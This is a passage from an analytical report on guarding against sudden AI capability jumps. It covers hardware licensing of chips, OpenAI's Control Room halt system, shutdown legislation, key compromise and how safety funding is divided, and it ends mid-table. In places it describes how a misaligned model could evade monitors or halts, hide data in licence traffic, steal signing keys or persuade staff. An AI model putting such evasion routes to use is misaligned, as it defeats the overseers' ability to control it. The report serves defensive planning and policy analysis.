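Suppose the company's chips need a licence that lasts 30 days, and the regulator renews it on day 27. The chips can then run until day 57. The jump comes on day 30, so the licence allows up to 27 more days of use unless someone can revoke it.

The licence comes up for renewal on day 57, but the next scheduled check doesn't begin until day 60. A regulator who relies on the clean result from day 0 will renew the licence, and the new version will stay in use until the company learns of the danger on day 67. The licence shortens the period of danger only if renewal requires a new test.

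| Terms of the licence | Chips or new version stop on | Days of use after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed routinely | Day 67, when the company acts on its own check | 37 |
| 30 days, renewed only after a new test | Day 57 | 27 |
| 7 days, renewed only after a new test | Day 41 | 11 |
| Any length, valid only for approved weights | Day 30, before the new version runs | 0 |

The seven-day licence takes longer to catch a dangerous model than its length suggests, because testing also takes a week. The test that begins on day 27 covers the version from before the jump, so the regulator renews the licence on day 34. The next test covers the new version and reveals the danger by day 41. Testing would also have to be continuous.

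A company could weaken any of these limits by saving up licences. With a spare 30-day licence, its chips could run until day 87. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they demand signed evidence from each chip that it has used its old ones.

A licence is hard to revoke early if the chip can work offline. In the security-block design, however, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so anyone who can cut power to the building can cancel the licence of every chip inside. They would first have to see a reason to do so.

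The last row of the table depends on licences that permit only particular model weights, an idea Petrie leaves for future work. The day-30 version wouldn't match any licence, so the chips wouldn't run it, even if nobody had noticed the jump. This would be a hardware form of "stop unless safety is shown". But chips used for post-training would need a looser licence, because post-training keeps changing the weights, so the new version could still run on those chips and do harm.

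### Halting many machines at once

The best-documented halting system in use today is software that belongs to one company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. It isn't a chip feature. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it stops a job:

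1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in the job and finds a possible problem.
2. If the job has to stop, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

OpenAI reports that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company is trying to eliminate this delay, which comes from temporary copies of earlier permission checks. If Control Room breaks down, or someone tampers with it or switches it off, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research.

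Control Room stops all jobs by default if it fails, but while it is working, jobs continue until a person or a monitor objects. On day 30, the staff and probably the monitor see only that the new version is better at programming, so neither orders a halt. If the order comes on day 67, the new version has already been running for 37 days, and the 35 seconds it takes to halt add about one part in 90,000 to that time. Faster halting is useful once someone has noticed an attack in progress, but it doesn't help anyone notice sooner, and it can't undo what the model has already done, such as planting a program on another computer.

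Governments could seek similar powers over several companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill introduced in July 2026, would require a means of shutting down powerful AI systems and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown, but again only after certain incidents.

A shutdown order is much easier to carry out while the model is still in data centres. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown fairly straightforward there. They are unsure whether anyone could stop every copy if the model had spread to personal computers, even by shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

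### What each control can restrict

Barnett and colleagues distinguish three activities that a government might want to restrict: training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). Once a dangerous model exists, it is too late to limit training, and authorities have to control the model's use. A limit on very large training runs would also not have prevented the jump in the 60-day case, because the new ability came from post-training. Chips designed only for inference could prevent training and post-training on the machines that use them, but people could still run any model they already had.

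The table applies this distinction and the three conditions for surviving a jump to each control.

| Control | Activities it can restrict | In force before the jump? | Works without anyone noticing? | Strong enough for the more capable model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | None by itself | Available on recent chips | Shows that weights changed, but not what they can do | If nobody can forge a signature |
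| Location check | None by itself | NVIDIA is still developing it | Yes, but it detects moved chips, not new abilities | If nobody can forge a signature or fake the timing |
| Licence renewed routinely | All three | Only proposed | No | If nobody can forge a licence or bypass the check |
| Licence that needs a new test | All three | Only proposed | Yes, after a delay | As above, and if the test finds the ability |
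| Licence for approved weights | Mainly inference | Only proposed | Yes | If nobody can forge a licence or bypass the check |
| Halt on order | All three, within one company | Yes, at OpenAI | Only if a monitor detects a problem | If the model can't evade the monitor or the halt |

In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated data-centre controls, such as kill switches, as technically ready. They gave chip-level controls and hardware location tracking their lowest grade, which is for ideas that lack a working prototype. Location checks have advanced since then, but versions that could withstand determined tampering still need research, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

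### What US law may require

The US measures closest to taking effect are meant to keep chips away from China. The Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips have a means of detecting illegal diversion. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to comply and lets it choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman makes the sensible objection that smugglers could move the evidence if they knew when inspectors were coming.

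Industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could track the chips.

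In November, Congress was considering the act and two other chip-security bills for its annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for stronger chip restrictions, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The central one would ban sales of NVIDIA Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

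The Chip Security Act would do little in the 60-day case. It covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so an American company could run the new version in a US data centre without violating the Act. The Act may still help indirectly by giving manufacturers a reason to build the secure hardware that a licensing system would also need.

### Old chips, new designs and tampering

These controls work only on chips that have them. A firmware update might add licensing to many chips already sold, since public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features. Owners would have little reason to install the update by choice. Petrie suggests that governments could require it, or that warranties or future purchases could depend on keeping chips up to date. A 2024 estimate was that firmware licensing could be ready within a year and a hardware version in two to four years.

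New chips would then take time to outnumber old ones. Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every chip made during those two years had an off-switch, older chips without one would supply about a tenth of all computing power at the end. But that tenth would equal all the computing power that existed two years earlier, enough to repeat the largest training runs of that time.

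Firmware is also a weak place to enforce licensing when the danger is a model that can find security holes. One flaw in an official release could let owners bypass licensing on every chip that still accepted that release. The security blocks are harder to defeat because an attacker would have to disable them without damaging the circuits they control. If an attacker can do this to a single block 99% of the time, and a chip has 1,000 blocks, the chance of defeating them all is about 1 in 23,000. This assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a flaw in a design shared by all the blocks could let an attacker defeat them all at once.

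Petrie mainly wants to protect against a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a state is a more ambitious goal, since a state might influence the chip's design or manufacture. A model confined to a data centre can't edit circuits with an ion beam, but it might steal the regulator's signing key or persuade a person to help.

Licensing can also conflict with keeping a model's weights secure. Each licence request sends out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data, in which a misaligned model might hide information. If 10,000 chips each sent one request a day, they would send 100 megabytes a day in total. Copying 2 terabytes of weights at that rate would take about 55 years, but a secret training method or a short message could get out in a day. An isolated data centre would need to ensure that the model couldn't influence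 what the chips send.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A licence controls access to chips, but AI also advances through better algorithms. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After five years, training it would take about 310 chips, which a group could more easily obtain without a licence. Barnett and colleagues conclude that governments might eventually also have to restrict some algorithmic research or monitor consumer computers, and they acknowledge how far this would extend government power over AI development.

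Sudden improvements are the hardest to plan for. A limit on computing power, such as a cap on the amount used for AI research, would not block a new method that needed no extra chips. Someone who stole the method could also use it on unlicensed chips, and would need far fewer of them to run a finished model than to train one.

### The power of whoever holds the keys

The people who sign licences can decide which companies or countries may use their own computers. *Resourced Authority* places governing authority in the signing key. A government with sole control of the key could threaten to switch off a foreign customer's data centres for reasons unrelated to safety. A thief who had the key could produce unlimited licences. If every copy of the key were destroyed, the chips would stop working permanently.

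Petrie's designs allow several key holders and can require some fraction of them, perhaps two-thirds, to sign. Suppose three regulators each have a 5% chance of having their key stolen and a separate 5% chance of losing it.

| Rule for issuing licences | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
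| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring signatures from two of the three regulators reduces both risks and prevents any one government from single-handedly switching the chips off or keeping them running. It also makes a halt harder to arrange, because the chips stop only when two regulators refuse to sign. The calculation assumes that the regulators fail independently, which wouldn't be true if someone found a flaw in the mathematics they all used.

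### When the signatures themselves fail

That possibility became much less remote on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government promptly, say there is no immediate threat to the public, and are withholding their methods.

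The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether it affects a particular chip design. The main version of Petrie's security block uses ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, and builds the regulator's public key permanently into the circuit. If ECDSA turned out to be weak, anyone who knew how to exploit the weakness could forge a licence that the chip would accept, and no software update could repair the circuit. Firmware licensing could switch to another algorithm through an update, but the update itself needs a signature. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature could install firmware with no licensing. Forged signatures would undermine attestation and location checks in the same way.

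A licensing system that is already running on day 30 and needs nobody to notice the jump could still fail the condition that a measure be strong enough. If the new version can find a flaw in the signature, it could write its own licences, and the chips would still show that everything was in order.

The newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, don't share these weaknesses. They are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had already supported the US government's call to adopt these standards faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Chip designers can adopt the new standards too, but only for chips that haven't yet gone into production.

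Relying on one algorithm for a chip's whole working life would still be unwise, because a weakness can go unnoticed for years. Petrie therefore recommends several types of security block in each chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, some a secret key shared with the regulator, and some no cryptographic algorithm at all. A block of the last kind stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of use, an attacker who had seen every licence might know half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of a licence would take about a year at one guess a second. If the block chose new bits after each wrong guess, guessing would take only about three weeks, because some choices would include mostly bits that the attacker knew. Even a model that was brilliant at mathematics couldn't calculate the missing bits, because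 they follow no formula.

Controls on data-centre equipment can work without signatures. A company could put the power supply on a timer that two people have to reset by hand every week, after a new test. Like a licence, the timer would stop the machines unless someone acted. A model that had broken every signature scheme in the building would still have to persuade both people to reset it.

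## When a measure that survives a jump deserves priority

Isolated data centres, default stops and licensed chips cost money or slow work, and the jump they guard against may never come. The same money and staff could go to evaluations and monitoring, which may protect people better if capability grows smoothly. How to divide the effort depends on how likely a jump is, how much harm it would do, and how much work others will do anyway.

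### Why early work may count for more in a fast transition

*Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014) is an early argument for preparing for a fast takeoff. Takeoff here means the passage from AI of nearly human ability to AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one months, weeks or days. A company that checks its models every 60 days would probably see at least one jump between checks during a takeoff of a few months, though a fast takeoff and a jump between checks aren't the same thing.

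Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a slow takeoff, researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, which could make their work several times more valuable.
2. Concern also spreads through society, and the total amount of safety work could grow to hundreds of times what people had done before.
3. In a fast takeoff there is little time for either, so people have to rely mostly on work they did in advance.
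4. Each extra unit of work adds less than the one before it.
5. A unit of work done today therefore adds more in the fast case, where it joins a much smaller total.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the value of one more unit of work is one divided by the total, and that people will do 100 units of work if the takeoff is fast and 10,000 if it is slow. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the next unit should go to the fast case when

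p × 1/100 > (1 − p) × 1/10,000

which holds whenever p is above about 1%.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains why it is reasonable to treat the value of an extra unit of work as proportional to one divided by the total work already done. If people can't tell even roughly how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort is about equally likely to solve it. Suppose a safety problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 units of work. Then 100 units give a 25% chance of solving it, and 10,000 units give a 75% chance. Doubling the effort adds about 7.5 percentage points in either case, but it takes 100 more units in the first case and 10,000 more in the second.

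The rule fails when part of a job has a known minimum cost. If a secure data centre costs at least 1,000 units to build, the 101st unit adds no protection. The argument therefore suits research better than construction, where a company must spend the whole sum or choose something cheaper.

The 1% threshold is also sensitive to its assumptions. It rises to about 9% if the value of extra work falls with the square root of total work instead of with the total. The gap in total work between a fast and a slow takeoff may have narrowed since 2014, because some of the attention that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected from a slow takeoff has already arrived. If people would now do 1,000 units of work before a fast takeoff instead of 100, the threshold is again about 9%.

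### Work that industry would do anyway

If capability grew slowly, much of the extra work on alignment would come from companies with products to sell. Weaker AI systems would already matter a great deal to the economy before dangerous ones arrived. Their faults would drive customers away, so industry would work on many alignment problems without thinking about catastrophe. People who do worry about catastrophe could then look for the problems that industry was likely to miss. If capability jumped suddenly, the danger might never look much more obvious than it does now, and those people would have to do most of the relevant research themselves.

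However, companies have most reason to fix the faults that customers notice. Rude answers will get attention quickly, but customers won't complain about a deception they haven't detected. A company also has less reason to secure its model's weights because it would bear only part of the harm from a theft. Problems like these could remain neglected even if capability grows slowly, which strengthens the argument for working on them but weakens the argument for giving priority to a sudden jump.

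### Estimates that point both ways

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the argument into a formula. It compares AI that arrives soon, within 20 years, with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now, so it concerns dates and not speed, but the reasoning is the same. The value of a unit of work on the early case, divided by its value on the later case, is

(ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total work on the later case ÷ total work on the early case)

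where relevance means how well today's work will fit the problem when it comes. Cotton-Barratt collected eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work, later ÷ early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
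| Work already done, later ÷ early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so a unit of work on the early case would do about three times as much good as one on the later case, even though the early case seemed less likely. The last row belongs to a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later. In that model the result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as the early one.

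The second model suits the training of new researchers, who can go on to train others. The first model fits weight security better, because securing one server doesn't lead others to be secured. But the estimates vary too widely to settle much. Multiplying the lowest figures in the first three rows gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt concluded mainly that neither case was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and warned that the results depended heavily on the rule of one divided by the total.

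### Choosing between two measures

A company can make a similar comparison between two measures that cost the same. These figures, too, are invented. Measure A, perhaps a set of safeguards that follow test results, prevents 80% of the harm if capability grows smoothly but only 10% after a jump. Measure B, perhaps an isolated data centre, prevents 40% without a jump and 35% with one. If p is the probability of a jump, and a jump would make the harm H times as large, B prevents more harm on average when

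0.25 × H × p > 0.40 × (1 − p)

because it prevents 25 percentage points more than A after a jump and 40 points less without one.

| Harm after a jump, compared with harm without one | B is better if the probability of a jump is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 62% |
| 10 times as large | 14% |
| 100 times as large | 1.6% |

Two people who agree that a jump has a 20% chance can therefore disagree about B if one expects a jump to be far more harmful than the other does. If B costs twice as much as A, the same money buys half as much protection, and the 14% threshold rises to 44%.

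The comparison changes again for a company that already has A. Suppose it can add either B or a second measure just like A, and that each stops its usual share of the harm the first measure misses. The second A-type measure would prevent another 16% of the harm without a jump and another 9% after one. B would prevent another 8% without a jump and another 31.5% after one. If a jump makes the harm ten times as large, B is the better choice when the probability of a jump is above about 3%. A company that thinks jumps are unlikely may therefore be right to start with A and add B next.

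B also prevents 40% of the harm if no jump comes, so the company doesn't waste its money if it wrongly expects one. A commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) similarly argues that work aimed at powerful AI arriving early usually stays useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well.

Surviving a jump may be worth less, though, if other disasters are likely to follow it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to the date when AI fully automates AI research. It estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more when that date is 2035 than when it is 2027. One reason is that a later takeoff would probably be slower, which would make it harder for a small group to seize power. At the upper end of that estimate, someone who could reduce takeover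 risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer the 2027 case only if they could reduce it by more than 1.5 points there.

Forethought calls this rough and says it could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. The effect on the choice between A and B would be modest. If preventing harm after a jump were worth a third less, the threshold would rise from 14% to 19%. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers who can start now may do most good by preparing for the early case, while large sums of money may do more in the 2035 case because they take time to spend well.

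### Early work on systems nobody has seen

Preparation can also be misdirected. In the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord thought that specific research might have less than a tenth of the expected value if done now instead of later. Researchers might choose the wrong risk or approach, do something that others would have done anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools would make easy.

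In the example with 100 and 10,000 units, suppose a unit saved for the slow case does ten times as much good as it would today. The threshold for working on the fast case then rises from 1% to about 9%. It doesn't rise further because a fast takeoff removes the option of doing the work later.

Ord recommended that people first build flexible resources, such as money, influence and a larger community of researchers, which they can direct at whatever turns out to matter. That is good advice when there will be time to use them, but in the 60-day case, unspent money on day 30 doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights. Ord also recognised that some projects have many stages that must happen in order, so extra people can't make up for a late start. He was unsure how many years of lead time this justified, but secure buildings and new chips need several.

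The difficulty of predicting what future AI will be like is a bigger problem for some safety measures than for others. A method for training honest models may fail on a new kind of AI, while a physical limit on how much data can leave a building works the same way whatever kind of AI is inside. A company can therefore build the limit early with less risk of solving the wrong problem.

### If the fast case is close to hopeless

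A sudden jump could be both the most harmful case and the one that preparation does least to improve. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses two puzzles to show how this combination can mislead people. One puzzle pays $1,000, but a solver has a 0.1% chance of finishing it within an hour. The other pays $1, and almost anyone can solve it. A coin toss decides which one is in a closed box. An hour spent on the box is worth just under $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success of about half gives $250, which is far too high.

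Someone who multiplies the enormous harm from a jump by the average effectiveness of safety work makes the same mistake. The comparison of A and B depends on how well B works after a jump. If B prevents 12% of the harm instead of 35%, and the harm is ten times as large, B is better than A only when the probability of a jump is above 67%. If B prevents 10% or less, it is never better.

The size of the jump also matters. A small jump may leave A working, and an enormous one may defeat both measures. The case for B therefore depends on the probability of a jump large enough to defeat A but not B, which can be much lower than the probability of any jump at all.

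Giving up on the fast case also requires evidence. In the example of a problem that could take 10 to 100,000 units of work, the first 100 units left a 75% chance of failure, but the next unit still did far more good in the fast case than in the slow one. Ignoring the fast case is justified only for someone confident that the problem needs much more work than anyone could do in advance.

### If a jump is very unlikely

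At some point a jump is too unlikely to justify choosing B over A. If a jump has a 0.1% chance, the harm from it has to be about 1,600 times as large before B is better than A. A company can't estimate the probability from past jumps precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on, and people can be tempted to pick whichever figure suits them.

Ord warns governments against dismissing an early arrival of transformative AI just because experts also find a later one credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts also think it might not. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks specialists in AI risk may already be betting on one rather than only hedging against it.

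### Making a jump less likely

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2014 argument has a second conclusion, which limits the first. They thought a slow takeoff was more likely to go well, so people should try to bring one about. Technical safety researchers could reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because their work would matter most in that case. But they called it a mistake to choose an overall strategy on that assumption, "precisely because our decisions may affect the probability of a fast takeoff".

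They illustrated this with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. Such a system would probably be hard to understand and control, so people who take a fast takeoff for granted have reason to oppose it. But because it is opaque, it might also be slower to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who counts both effects might prefer it. They also worried that publicising the power of recursive self-improvement could encourage people to build systems that use it.

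Suppose the harm is 100 units without a jump and 1,000 with one, and a jump has a 20% chance. With the invented measure A in place, the expected harm is 196 units. Replacing A with B reduces it to 178, while keeping A and halving the chance of a jump reduces it to 108. A waiting period or a cap on research computing could therefore be worth more than a stronger barrier, if it halved the chance of a jump.

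Slower growth does less good if people don't use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which by itself increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged.

Gan's scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if a company develops AI at full speed. To stay below a fixed monthly limit on risk, the company has to make its final model about 57 times safer. If it put all its computing power into safety research, this would take at least 17 months. It has 30 months in total, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the company can delay for another 12 before a rival catches up.

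One plan in the model is to do only safety research at first and then repeat the full-speed development path. By then the company has far more computing power, so development needs a smaller share of it and the rest can go to more safety research. If research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

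Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research produces. If that research is half as productive as Gan assumes, making the final model safe enough takes at least 34 months, and the company can't meet both limits however it divides its computing power.

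## Whether the field spends too little on these measures

The value of another month of research or another dollar also depends on where the rest of the effort goes. One claim is that the field underinvests in measures that survive a jump because gradualist measures look cheaper and are easier for company leaders, funders or officials to understand and verify. This claim has three parts: measures that survive a jump get a small share of the effort, they deserve more, and those two advantages of gradualist measures explain the shortfall. Someone could accept the first part and reject the rest, since a small share may be all that these measures can usefully absorb.

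### Where the money and staff go

No published totals separate gradualist measures from the others, so the evidence is patchy. Michael Dickens reviewed the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The review's summary covers 34 areas and 77 organisations, and puts spending on implementation, such as drafting laws and persuading officials to adopt them, at less than 10% of spending on research. But Dickens examined only two areas closely, advocacy about AI risk and AI's effects on animals, and made no serious attempt to measure how much money goes to research and how much to advocacy. The figure is a rough sign that few people work on turning advance commitments into law, but it isn't enough to show whether the field spends too little on weight security or chips.

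Spending has grown so fast that older figures are soon out of date. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion between them this year, although that total counts some money twice. Neither source breaks its figures down by type of safety measure.

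One older breakdown does show a tilt towards gradualist measures. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) recorded $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024, and 68% of that money went to evaluations and benchmarks. But those grants were only a sixth of what it committed that year, and its largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research.

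Staff numbers show a similar mixture. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety. Its entries add up to 100 people at organisations that specialise in evaluations, 122 in interpretability (the study of how models work inside), 21 in AI security, and 13 in theory and provable guarantees. The list has no category for chips or for advance commitments.

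These numbers are estimates from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and readers thought some were too low. One reader calculated that the list might be missing a third to a half of the people in the field. The count of 21 almost certainly understates work on weight security, because the list leaves out AI companies' security departments, as well as RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which have both studied how to protect AI data centres.

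No company publishes what it spends on protecting its weights. The SL5 Task Force gives some idea of the scale of outside work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as working with over 50 participants from AI companies, government and industry, most of whom presumably have other jobs.

For chip-based measures, one of the few published figures comes from Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which offers $2 million to $10 million for research such as prototypes of location checks and limits on data flow. Governments spend far more on making chips faster. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department signed letters of intent for up to $874 million in chip research (Jamison 2026, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*). Three of the awards, worth up to $685 million together,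 are for optical links, memory and packaging, according to NIST.

The first part of the claim is therefore probably true of hardware controls and efforts to make commitments binding. It is uncertain for weight security, because companies keep their own spending secret, and false for alignment research as a whole.

### What experts would fund next

The small share of spending that goes to these measures is too low only if extra money would do more good there than elsewhere. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant how far solving an area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

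| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |

The experts rated weight security exactly as important as evaluations of hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying importance by tractability, which gives 19.1 for the evaluations and 14.6 for weight security, so the whole difference comes from tractability. A question about $10 million puts expensive projects at a disadvantage. If a secure data centre costs $1 billion, $10 million won't pay for one, however valuable it would be.

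O'Brien and colleagues recommended larger, coordinated security programmes over two to five years. They also called dangerous-capability evaluations underfunded relative to their importance. Their results support spending more on both, but not moving money from evaluations to security.

Only three to seven people rated each area in the table, and about a tenth of those invited took part in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance, so the results don't cover advance commitments. Three of the ten topics on which experts disagreed most were in hardware and infrastructure security.

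Counting evaluations as competitors also makes the other measures look more neglected than they are. A default stop ends only when somebody has tested the model, and some of the proposed chip licences would need a new test before each renewal. Money for faster and better tests therefore helps measures that survive a jump. The top-rated area, forecasting new abilities, could help people prepare for jumps or avoid them.

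### Are gradualist measures really cheaper?

The prices that people have published cover very different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Item | Known cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra at the Zero Energy test | $168 (median) | Constantin |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks | $68 million over three years | Coefficient Giving |
| Location checks for chips | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
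| Full-scale data centres at the highest security level | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo |
| Chips redesigned with off-switches | No total; about 0.5% of the chip's area | Petrie |
| Delaying a frontier model | No published figure | None |

The claim is right that evaluations are much cheaper than secure data centres. But cost alone can't explain why location checks have received so little money, because they would cost less than some evaluation programmes.

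The cost of high security may also be small compared with the cost of the data centres themselves. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If they spend $300 billion a year for three years, adding $30 billion for security over that period would increase the total by about 3%. IAPS adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added later. For data centres that only run finished models, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators could build highly secure ones today with proven technologies. A company would still need an equally secure place for post-training.

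Nearly all the expense of an advance commitment, by contrast, comes from keeping it. If a new model would bring in $200 million a week, a 14-day wait delays $400 million in sales. Most of those sales still come two weeks later if every company waits, but if a rival uses the time to win customers permanently, the loss could be many times larger.

Gradualist measures can save a company money because it may never have to pay for strong safeguards. Suppose testing costs $20 million a year, strong safeguards cost $1 billion, and there is a 25% chance that this year's tests will show a need for them. A company that waits for the results expects to spend $270 million, while one that builds the safeguards in advance spends $1 billion. Waiting saves an average of $730 million if capability grows smoothly, but after a sudden jump the company that waited would not have the safeguards when it needed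 them.

Shah and colleagues make a stronger argument, that full protection against completely unpredictable gains in capability would be economically infeasible. This is a convincing reason not to demand safeguards that could withstand any model, but a weaker objection to preparing for a jump of limited size. Some protections, such as not installing a data cable, also cost no more if the model turns out to be twice as capable.

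### Wei Dai's argument about legible problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that the problems leaders can easily see are the wrong ones to work on. Dai's examples include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants humans to go extinct. Company leaders and officials understand these problems, so they are unlikely to allow a release until someone has solved them, but they may allow one while problems they don't understand remain unsolved.

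Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Suppose a company will release a powerful model as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders can see. Those problems will take 18 months to solve, and one the leaders can't see would take 24, so the release comes six months too early. If extra researchers solve the visible problems in 12 months, it comes a year too early. If someone instead makes the leaders understand the hidden problem, they wait 24 months. Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible matters more than working directly on either kind.

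Dai adds that researchers and funders are also likely to overlook problems that leaders can't see. This part of the argument bears most directly on underinvestment, and it could apply to sudden jumps in capability, since a company whose models have improved smoothly has never seen one.

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if they knew it was dangerous.

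Events in 2026 partly support the doubters. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, even though its leaders could clearly see the problem. The company also paused some training that summer because of related worries, so visible problems do seem to slow companies down, but not for long enough to solve them.

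Dai replied to one doubter that the argument still works if you replace "legible" with "likely to hold up a release". That makes the argument harder to refute but less useful, because someone then has to find out which problems hold up releases.

Another reply, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that some legible problems have to be solved first. Researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. Many problems may also be legible because they matter, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent work.

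One commenter suggested that many researchers expect hidden problems to become obvious as AI improves, so they would rather prepare solutions than spend time persuading people. A sudden jump would undermine this expectation, because a problem might become obvious only after it had caused damage. But a jump would also make early preparation more valuable.

### How well legibility fits the gaps

If legibility decided where effort goes, the most legible measures should be doing best.

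| Measure | Legible to governments? | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
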